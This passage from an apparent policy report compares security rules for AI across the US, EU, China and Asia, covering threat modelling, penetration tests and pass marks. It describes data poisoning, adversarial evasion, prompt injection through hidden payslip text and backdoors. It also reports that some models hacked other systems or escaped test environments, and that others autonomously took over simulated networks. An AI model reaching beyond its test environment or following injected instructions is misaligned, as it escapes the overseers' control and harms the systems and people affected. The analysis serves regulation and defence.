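The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and must keep models from hacking into other systems. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had hacked into other systems or reached beyond their test environments. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers do not specifically address theft of model weights or outsiders who manipulate a model through its inputs.

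The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce the controls. They must have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

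The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are due. This can work if the auditors help to test the standards, but a company can meet the December deadline with a signed contract and no audit. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The accord and the December dates do not specify a test, a minimum audit scope or a result that models must reach, so auditors may check each company only against its own standards, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

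The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord leaves open turning the measures into law later.

### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

Federal agencies have less freedom than private companies because US law requires them to secure their information systems, which they do using controls from SP 800-53. Once an AI overlay is final, an agency could apply it before approving an AI system for use, and the supplier would have to provide the evidence. Executive Order 14409 also told CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies within 30 days. Those directives are about defending the government's own networks, so they do not require AI developers to test their models.

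Procurement extends such duties to suppliers. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI Focused Executive Orders* reports that, under a July 2025 order on bias in AI, federal contracts for large language models must include clauses that could make vendors pay for breaching the order's principles. Those principles do not concern security, but the government could use similar clauses to require SP 800-218A or an overlay. The government would also have to fill in the blanks in controls such as SA-11(02), since a supplier could otherwise comply with a poor threat model.

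Defence contracts already make NIST guidance binding for ordinary cybersecurity. Contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information must apply SP 800-171, a set of 110 requirements that NIST derived largely from SP 800-53. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme checks whether they do, in some cases through an outside assessor. A contractor without the required status can lose the chance to bid. The defence authorisation act for 2026 extends this approach to AI by requiring the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to build that framework into its contracting rules.

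The department has many opportunities to use such clauses. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the department announced agreements in May with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. A developer that has to harden a model for those networks may use some of the same protections for other customers, though it is not required to.

Consumer protection law also applies to companies that sell nothing to the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company that falsely advertises that it follows the AI RMF, for example, is engaging in a deceptive practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2015, ruling in the FTC's case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals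 court confirmed that poor cybersecurity can be an unfair practice. The FTC cannot use this power against banks, but it could act against a company that supplies a bank's language model.

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the FTC subpoenaed two of the largest AI developers over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the probe could lead it to change how it designs its models.

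The same power could give the accord some legal effect. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC would find it much harder to challenge a company whose auditor had made only a superficial check, because the company never promised a particular test. The frameworks that SB 53 requires have the same weakness.

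To judge unfairness, the FTC or a court needs some idea of what a careful company would have done, and NIST's guidance is an obvious place to look. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, predicts that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is plausible for a final version, but for now a defendant could reply that the profile is a preliminary draft that calls its own priorities subjective. The profile's outcomes also do not distinguish a good test from a poor one. Outside sectors with their own rules, such as medical devices under the Food and Drug Administration, even a final version would therefore help a plaintiff more against a company that had done nothing than against one that had tested badly.

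## Threat models and penetration tests as legal conditions: medical devices, finance and vehicles

Medical device makers, financial companies and carmakers must follow security rules that regulators wrote mainly for ordinary software. Some of these rules specify more exactly than the AI laws what a threat model must contain or who must carry out penetration tests. They also apply to products that contain AI, but a product can pass demanding tests of its servers and connections even if no one has tested how its model reacts to poisoned data or crafted inputs.

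### Medical devices: what the statute requires

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to anyone who asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a "cyber device". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the official text of the section, defines this as a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The company must:

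- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
- issue patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities
- provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the device's software components.

The section does not mention threat models, penetration tests or AI. "Reasonable assurance" is about as open as the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity in the EU AI Act, but the procedure is much stricter. The bank in the earlier example assesses its own credit-scoring system, whereas a device maker must, before selling the device, give the FDA whatever information the agency requires to check that these duties are met. Won and Shapiro (2023) noted in *It's the Law Now* that on 1 October 2023 the FDA would add the section to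 its "refuse to accept" checklist, which it uses to turn away incomplete applications before reviewing them.

The software bill of materials is less useful for AI than for ordinary software. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used program, a hospital can search the list to see which of its devices contain that program. A pre-trained model might appear on the list as a single component, but the statute does not require the company to list the model's training data.

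### What the FDA expects to see

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, gives the details. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, it replaced a June 2025 version and was revised to match new rules on quality management. The guidance is not binding, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law, but few will want to argue for one because the FDA decides whether they can sell the device. In one of the agency's examples, a nursing-station alarm lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The FDA would probably refuse clearance if the maker could not supply adequate data.

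A company that sells software to look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays should write a threat model that covers the whole system, including the hospital network and the update server, at every stage from the supply chain to disposal. The threat model should also state its assumptions. The FDA recommends treating hospital networks as hostile and assuming that an attacker can alter, drop or replay the data on them. The company can choose its threat modelling method but should explain the choice.

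The agency considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of an attack from past data, so it tells companies to assess risk by judging how easily someone could exploit each weakness. Under this approach, the bank would assess how hard it is to poison the training data instead of guessing how likely borrowers are to do it.

The company should then submit at least four kinds of "architecture view", each with diagrams and an explanation:

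- a global view of the device and all its connections
- a multi-patient harm view, which shows how the system withstands an attack on many patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a network
- an update view, which follows a patch from the company's server to the device
- security use case views for each function where a breach could affect safety or effectiveness, such as reporting a diagnosis.

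A reviewer should be able to trace data, code and commands between any two parts of the system. With a complete diagram, the reviewer can check which measure protects each connection, which makes an overlooked attack route easier to notice.

The FDA's advice on testing is similarly detailed. Companies should test whether each security requirement works and whether each measure counters the threat it is meant for. They should also look for vulnerabilities, for example by fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed or unexpected data. The report of a penetration test should describe the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings, so a reviewer can judge how thorough and skilled the work was. If outsiders did the test, the FDA wants their original report. The company should also justify every finding it leaves unfixed.

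The guidance sets no minimum duration for a penetration test, and the company proposes its own criteria for accepting risks. The closest the guidance comes to a fixed pass mark is its recommendation that companies design out every vulnerability in CISA's public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Anyone can check a device against that catalogue, but it lists flaws in particular software products, so the check would miss a weakness found only in one company's X-ray model.

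### How much of this reaches the model

The guidance mentions AI once, to make clear that its general security objectives also apply to devices containing AI. It does not name data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection.

Some of its measures still help. If the hospital's scanner digitally signs each X-ray, the software can reject an image that an attacker altered on the network. But the FDA points out that such checks verify the integrity of data, not its validity, so it also recommends checking that incoming data has the right format and stays within safe limits. An attacker who altered the X-ray on the scanner before it was signed could get past all of these checks, because the file would have a normal format, normal pixel values and a genuine signature.

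The recommended tests could miss the same attack. Fuzz testing mostly shows whether strange data makes a program crash or misbehave, and its random changes will rarely produce an adversarial example, which is a well-formed image. A penetration tester who breaks into the image server will report the break-in, but not how often a crafted image makes the software miss a collapsed lung. The guidance does not prompt companies to include evasion in their threat models, though a careful company would do so and would then have to test its defences.

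The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) would close part of this gap. It lists data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion and stealing, and some less commonly listed threats, such as attacks that make a model's performance drift. It does not mention prompt injection. Under the draft, the FDA would expect companies to add AI-specific threats to the threat model, provide a security use case view that covers the AI, and explain why their tests suit the model's risks.

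The draft sets only two tests as a minimum, fuzz testing and penetration testing, both from ordinary software. A reviewer could still reject an application that relied on these tests alone, since the company would have to explain how they address evasion. But the draft gives the reviewer no list of attacks to demand and no success rate to compare results with.

Against evasion, the draft suggests adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples to make it resist them. This can make the model less accurate on ordinary images, so the most attack-resistant version is not necessarily the safest for patients. The agency wants companies to explain how they manage this trade-off. Suppose adversarial training halves the success rate of attacks but lowers the detection rate for collapsed lungs from 95% to 93%. Among 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, the software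 would miss 20 more, even if nobody attacked it.

The FDA still marks the draft "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, include finishing the draft and drafting guidance on generative AI. These are goals rather than deadlines, and one of the seven documents the agency hopes to finalise is left over from the previous year's list.

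The agency's work on generative AI is at an earlier stage. On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper inviting comments on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Its 26 questions include some on AI agents and on master files for foundation (general-purpose) models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential details that a device maker may rely on without seeing them. This could help a device maker whose supplier refuses to reveal how it trained or tested a closed model.

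According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The omission of prompt injection therefore matters mainly for future devices, such as one that reads a patient's records and could encounter instructions hidden in a referral letter.

### Finance: attacks on live systems

Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has required banks, insurers and most other financial companies to test their security. Article 24 requires all but the smallest to run a testing programme and, at least once a year, to carry out appropriate tests on every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers may be employees but must be independent. Article 25 lists examples of tests, including vulnerability scans, source code reviews and penetration tests, and the company chooses among them according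 to risk.

Companies whose failure could do wide damage must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, which are red-team exercises that imitate the attackers most likely to target the company. Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) contain the main rules, and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190 adds detail.

1. The authorities identify which companies must take part. They include banks of systemic importance, large payment companies and major trading venues. A small lender like the bank in the earlier example would probably not be among them.
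2. Each company must complete a test at least every three years, although its authority can change the interval.
3. The test must cover several or all of the company's critical or important functions, on the live systems that customers use. If a supplier runs some of those systems, the supplier has to take part.
4. A threat intelligence provider from outside the company studies who might attack it and how. A small control team inside the company then selects at least three scenarios.
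5. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks. The staff who defend the systems don't know that a test is under way.
6. Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the company draws up a plan to fix what they found.

A company may use its own red team if the authority agrees, but it must hire outside testers for every third test. The large banks that the European Central Bank classes as significant must always use outside testers.

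No AI law covered so far prescribes a security test in this much detail. However, the authority attests only that the test followed the rules, so a bank receives the attestation even if the red team reached every target.

DORA does not name data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection. Threat intelligence describes what known attackers have done, so it tends to steer testers towards phishing and stolen passwords. The rules do require the intelligence report to include a scenario in which someone corrupts data, which the red team could carry out by tampering with the bank's loan records. The control team may also choose one scenario based on a threat not yet seen, which could be an attack on a model.

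DORA's tests use live systems for realism, which suits some AI attacks better than others. A red team can easily upload a payslip with hidden text, though one success does not show how often the attack works. Data poisoning is harder to test on a live system. Poisoned data from borrowers would not affect the scoring model until the next quarterly retraining, and a 12-week attack could end before then. If the poisoning worked, it would change the scores of real applicants. A copy of the model is therefore a better target for this attack.

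DORA's wording is technology-neutral, so a bank cannot exclude a system from testing just because it contains AI. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, took this view in non-binding guidance in December 2025 and applied DORA's rules to AI systems throughout their life cycle. But a bank could still meet the yearly testing duty by testing the server that hosts its scoring model, without ever sending the model a misleading application.

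### New York: AI mainly as the attacker's tool

The New York State Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and other companies under a binding cybersecurity regulation known as Part 500. Covered companies must assess their risks and generally commission a penetration test every year, from both inside and outside their systems. In a letter published on 16 October 2024, the department explained how the regulation applies to AI and stated that the letter created no new requirements.

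The letter describes four risks. Two come from criminals who use AI, either to deceive staff with fake voices and videos or to speed up ordinary cyberattacks. The other two come from the large amounts of personal data that AI products collect and from dependence on suppliers. Most of the measures the letter recommends address these risks, such as choosing login methods that a deepfake cannot defeat.

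The letter also briefly addresses attacks on AI itself. It says that risk assessments should cover the company's own AI and its suppliers' AI, and that staff who build or run AI systems should learn how to defend them. Companies should also consider monitoring for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract personal data (a confidentiality attack). But the letter does not mention data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection, or call for testing the model. If the bank operated in New York, it could train its staff against deepfakes and pass its yearly penetration test without finding out whether hidden text can change a loan decision.

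In an October 2025 letter on outside service providers, the department advised companies to consider contract terms on acceptable uses of AI and on whether a supplier may train models on their data. Such terms protect the company's data from the supplier's model, but they do not show whether the model resists attack.

### Vehicles: a list of threats that manufacturers cannot ignore

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. The regulation applies in countries that have adopted it, including Japan and the EU members. In the EU it has covered all new cars since July 2024. It does not apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

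A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, it must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers every threat in Part A of Annex 5. The annex groups the threats under seven headings, such as servers, communication channels and software updates, and gives examples of attacks. Parts B and C list mitigations. The manufacturer must use any listed mitigation that is relevant to a risk it has found, or another suitable one if the listed mitigation would not be sufficient.

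The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the listed threats. The manufacturer must also carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests beforehand. The authority, or a technical service working for it, then tests a vehicle itself, sampling the measures and concentrating on high risks. The regulation specifies which threats to analyse, but not how hard anyone must attack the vehicle or what result the vehicle must achieve.

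The annex does not mention AI, data poisoning, evasion or prompt injection. This omission matters for attacks like one from 2020, when researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign and the camera system in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph. One of the annex's main mitigations is that the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. That would stop a forged message from another car, but it would not stop this attack, because the camera took a genuine picture of a real sign. The annex does list interference with sensors, under external connections, but a manufacturer might reasonably take that to mean jamming rather than tape on a sign.

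The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and after a published demonstration it could hardly call this attack irrelevant. But if the manufacturer omits evasion, the authority must first establish that evasion is relevant to that vehicle, whereas for a listed threat it can point to the annex.

The annex partly covers poisoning. It lists tampering with software before or during an update, which could include replacing a model file. It does not clearly cover an attacker who plants mislabelled images of road signs in the training data, because the manufacturer itself would then build, sign and deliver the faulty model.

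These gaps matter more for cars than for the bank's software, because most of the AI Act, including Article 15 and its list of AI attacks, does not apply directly to cars, and the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them too.

| Rule | Legal force | Threat modelling | Testing | Poisoning, evasion or prompt injection named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | Level 1 | Level 1 | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Advice, used in reviews before sale | Level 3 | Level 3 | No |
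| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft advice | Level 3 | Level 2 for attacks on AI | Poisoning and evasion |
| DORA, yearly tests | Binding | Level 2 | Level 2 | No |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Binding on selected companies | Level 3 | Level 3 | No |
| New York's Part 500 and AI letter | Regulation binding, letter explanatory | Level 2 | Level 2 | No |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Condition of type approval | Level 3 | Level 2 | No |

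### Retraining after the test

A new version of ordinary software usually contains new code, and engineers can inspect what has changed. Retraining can change how a model behaves while the surrounding code and connections stay the same, so rules triggered by software changes may not apply to retraining.

The clearest example is in the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, which lists a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect security if it leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. If such a change needs a new application, the company can submit a short account of critical vulnerabilities instead of the full security documentation. A company that retrained its X-ray model on images from a new hospital could argue that this was such a change, even though poisoned data would enter through the new images. The agency says it will still take known security concerns into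 account, but successful poisoning goes unnoticed, so it would not be a known concern.

The main problem under DORA is the three-year interval between threat-led tests. A bank that retrains its scoring model every quarter will put 12 new versions into service in that time, and even a yearly test would examine only one version in four.

A carmaker must notify the approval authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. When it sends a retrained sign-reading model to cars already on the road, it must decide for itself whether the new model has such an effect. It can't judge this properly without testing the model against altered signs, and the regulation does not specifically require that test.

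## Numerical pass marks: China's tests, and lighter rules elsewhere in Asia

GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets basic requirements for generative AI services. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, which puts it at level 4 of the four-level scale. None of the European and American rules already in force sets a test score that every AI model must reach. The Chinese standard's pass marks measure how often a model produces prohibited content or wrongly refuses a question, but not how often an attack succeeds.

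### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard, uses "Safety Requirements" in its title, while the drafters' English title uses "security requirements". CSET says it chose "safety" in most places because the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. A reader who knows only the drafters' title might expect tests against attackers.

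"Safety" is also an imperfect term, since many of the 31 risks concern censorship or ordinary law. Eight are kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power or the promotion of terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are grossly inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical or financial information. A model might produce any of these in response to an attack or an ordinary question, and the tests do not distinguish between the two.

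### The tests and their pass marks

The pass marks first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that China's national committee for cybersecurity standards released on 29 February 2024. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is a translation of it. The 2025 standard keeps the same pass marks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
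| Each source of training data | Random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, human check | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, software check | 10% of the items of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, human check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, software check | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
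| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The provider assembles the questions itself. The main bank needs at least 2,000, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", gender and health, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive topic. The provider should update all the banks at least once a month.

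Suppose a company tests a public chatbot. People check 1,000 answers and find a listed risk in 82, so 91.8% are acceptable. Software checks another 1,000 and finds a listed risk in 94, so 90.6% are acceptable. The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%), but also 18 of the 300 it should answer (6%). It fails because the limit for those wrongful refusals is 15 and it must pass every test. It would pass if it answered three more of those questions, although about one in 11 of its answers to the main question bank would still contain a listed risk.

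Because the scores are averages, a model can also pass despite failing completely on one subject. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a model that gives prohibited answers to all of them and acceptable answers to the rest scores about 97.5%. The refusal test is stricter, but if 20 of the 500 questions in its bank concern terrorism, a model that answers all 20 and refuses the rest would have a refusal rate of about 96% and would probably pass that test too. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

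The 2025 standard is less strict about pass marks than its predecessor, TC260-003, which makes them requirements in the main text. The new standard keeps only two there, the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers. It moves the others to an appendix headed "for reference", along with the sample sizes and the rules for the question banks. On a literal reading, a provider could claim to reach 90% after asking 50 easy questions, though a regulator who follows the appendix would not accept that.

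### The provisions on attackers

The main text of the 2025 standard also contains requirements that concern attackers. The provider must:

- regularly audit the software used in development for vulnerabilities
- regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers and that data poisoning can create
- continuously monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks
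- separate the computers that train the model from those that run it for users.

These provisions address attacks on AI more directly than the 2024 provisions in TC260-003. That document does not mention backdoors, and two of its three examples of malicious inputs are attacks on ordinary websites.

For most of them, however, the assessor only reads documents. Under the appendix, a provider meets the requirement on backdoors if it has a technical plan for finding and handling them and records showing that it did so. It meets the requirement on malicious inputs if it has a monitoring system, a detection method and logs. Nobody has to plant a backdoor to see whether the inspection finds it, or send hidden instructions and count how many get through. A provider whose monitor misses nine attacks out of ten could pass with complete logs. The standard is therefore at level 2 for tests against attackers.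 It also does not require a threat model, since the 31 risks describe bad outputs, not attackers or their routes.

The checks on training data offer little protection against poisoning. Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents among 10 million. The human check, a random sample of 4,000, has about a 10% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.999975^4,000). The software check covers a million documents and would probably include about 25 of them, but it screens for prohibited content, which a poisoned document may not contain. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs hardly any more poisoned documents for a larger dataset, so the human check becomes weaker as the dataset grows.

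### Does a high pass rate show resistance to attack?

A high pass rate can be some evidence that a model resists attack, depending on the questions. A provider may include jailbreaks in its question banks and add new ones in the monthly updates. A model that refused 99% of a varied set of recent jailbreaks would have shown resistance to those attacks. But the standard does not require jailbreaks, so a provider can also fill its banks with plainly worded questions that no attacker would use.

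The provider may also have trained the model on similar questions. The standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky outputs, using it to improve the model and then testing again. This is sensible, but the provider does not have to keep those questions out of its assessment bank. If the two banks overlap, a high score may only show that the model has learned to recognise the wording.

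An attacker can also try more than once. At a 10% failure rate, the highest the standard allows for answers, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A skilled attacker might do much better, because the 10% is measured on the provider's questions rather than the attacker's.

Some attacks also produce nothing that the tests would count as a failure. If the bank in the earlier example offered the public a chatbot that reads payslips, text hidden in a payslip could make it record a higher income. A wrong but plausible income is not among the 31 risks, so the chatbot could score 100% and still follow every hidden instruction. The pass rate helps a regulator estimate how often ordinary users will see prohibited content, but it is weak evidence of how well a chatbot resists attacks.

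### A recommended standard with a role in filing

A commercial catalogue lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as a recommended national standard, which is what "GB/T" means, but China's filing system gives it practical force. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, a binding regulation from 2023, require providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for that assessment. Under TC260-003, providers are to submit an assessment report when they file, and the introduction to the 2025 standard also mentions filing among the standard's purposes.

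The standard covers only services to the public, so it would not cover the language model that reads payslips for the bank's own loan officers.

Under TC260-003, a provider may assess its own service or hire an outside firm. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal assessments must sign the report. If the service fails a provision, the provider can explain how it plans to comply later or prove that a different measure is equally effective. The report then concludes that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not specify whether the regulator must reject such a service, which leaves the regulator considerable discretion.

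CSET considers it unclear how well the stricter measures in the 2025 standard can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard requires a new safety assessment only for "important" updates, so a company that releases many small ones may rarely have to repeat the tests.

### The Cybersecurity Law and a mandatory standard for agents

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Only one of the amendments, the new Article 20, specifically addresses AI. According to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the article commits the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. It is a statement of policy and gives developers no duty to model threats or test their systems.

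The law's general duties apply to AI services that run on networks. Operators must take technical measures against viruses, attacks and intrusions, keep logs for at least six months and have an emergency plan. How much protection they need depends on a five-rank scale of the harm a successful attack would do to individuals, society or national security. The scale covers the consequences of an attack, which are one part of a threat model, but not who might attack or how. For AI, the law is at level 1 for both threat modelling and testing.

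The amendment also raised the fines for operators that neglect these duties. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the maximum for ordinary network operators rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) for grave consequences such as a large-scale data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan in especially grave cases.

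Article 24 may matter more for AI in future, because it obliges network products and services to comply with mandatory national standards. On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China commissioned such a standard for AI agents (*国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, 2026). China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is drafting it with two public institutes. They have 18 months, so they should finish around the end of 2027.

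The agent standard will cover products and services for the public. Yi (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reports that it should turn broad safety limits into testable technical requirements and will serve as a legal basis for supervision and market access. The risks Yi lists include information leaks, loss of control over permissions and misuse of tools, which are much closer to the concerns of a threat model than the 31 content risks are. A test could, for example, count how often a hidden instruction makes an agent transfer money. The drafters have not yet published a text, so it is too early to say whether they will set a pass mark for such attacks or require a threat analysis.

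Other Chinese work is also at an early stage:

- China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) reports on a draft, released in July, for sorting AI applications by their security risks.
- Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led benchmark that will address data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It thus combines a problem that attackers can cause with one that needs no attacker, much as the word *anquan* does.
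- China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) notes that in September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which outlines principles.

### South Korea, Singapore and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and has been in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Providers of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, need a risk management plan, so the Act would cover the bank's scoring model if it were used in South Korea. The Act does not mention poisoning, evasion or prompt injection, and it does not require adversarial testing. A company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government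 has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Singapore relies on voluntary advice that directly addresses attacks. In 2024, its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide. The guidelines name attacks such as data poisoning and evasion, and advise owners to start with a risk assessment. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes the companion guide's measures as ones that owners "may consider", so owners don't have to adopt any of them. CSA has also released an addendum on AI agents for public consultation.

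Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that promotes research and use and contains no penalties. The government's voluntary AI guidelines for business ask companies to take appropriate security measures. The country's AI Safety Institute published a more detailed guide to red-teaming in 2024. Under it, a team studies how the system is built, develops attack scenarios, including prompt injection, carries them out and reports the weaknesses. An engineer at the bank could use the guide to plan a test of the payslip reader, but would have to decide which result counts as a pass.

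| Instrument | Legal force | Threat modelling | Testing against attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended; supports filing | None required | Level 2 (level 4 for prohibited content) |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| China: agent standard | Mandatory once issued | No text yet | No text yet |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Binding; low fines, not yet imposed | Level 2 | Level 1 |
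| Singapore: guidelines and companion guide | Voluntary | Level 3, barely | Level 2 |
| Japan: guidelines for business | Voluntary | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Japan: red-teaming guide | Voluntary | Level 3 | Level 3 |

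## How detailed a security rule should be, and whom it treats as the attacker

Most rules leave developers to decide which attackers to plan for, which tests to run and which result is good enough. China's 90% pass mark for the answers of public AI services is an exception. Supporters of more detailed rules argue that developers who are free to make these choices will pick a convenient threat model, that nobody can compare their test results with anyone else's, and that regulators have little to enforce. They therefore want a law or standard to prescribe the attackers, the tests and the pass mark. These objections to open-ended rules are persuasive, but prescribed tests have faults too.

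### Convenient threat models

If the bank in the earlier example decides which attackers to test against, it can choose weak ones. Its system met a 1% limit on wrong decisions only until the testers learned how it checks incomes. Even an honest bank might underestimate what attackers know, because testing against a well-informed attacker takes more time and money, and Article 15 of the AI Act does not require it.

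A rule could remove this choice by describing the attacker, as the EU code of practice does for theft of model weights. But attacks change faster than standards. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the measured success rate of attacks on an AI agent rose from 11% to 81% when new attacks replaced known ones. That agent would have passed a standard that listed only the known attacks and allowed a success rate of 15%.

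Attackers' skill has changed quickly too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic model became the first to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the job would take a person 20 hours. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

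Less than eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Shanklin (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

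The result does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model ran without its safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. The NCSC nevertheless says organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

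The code of practice describes outside attackers as having several months and up to €1 million. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. Even at ten times that cost, €1 million would pay for about 2,000 attempts. If attackers with that budget obtained such a model without its safeguards, they could therefore do far more than when the code appeared in July 2025.

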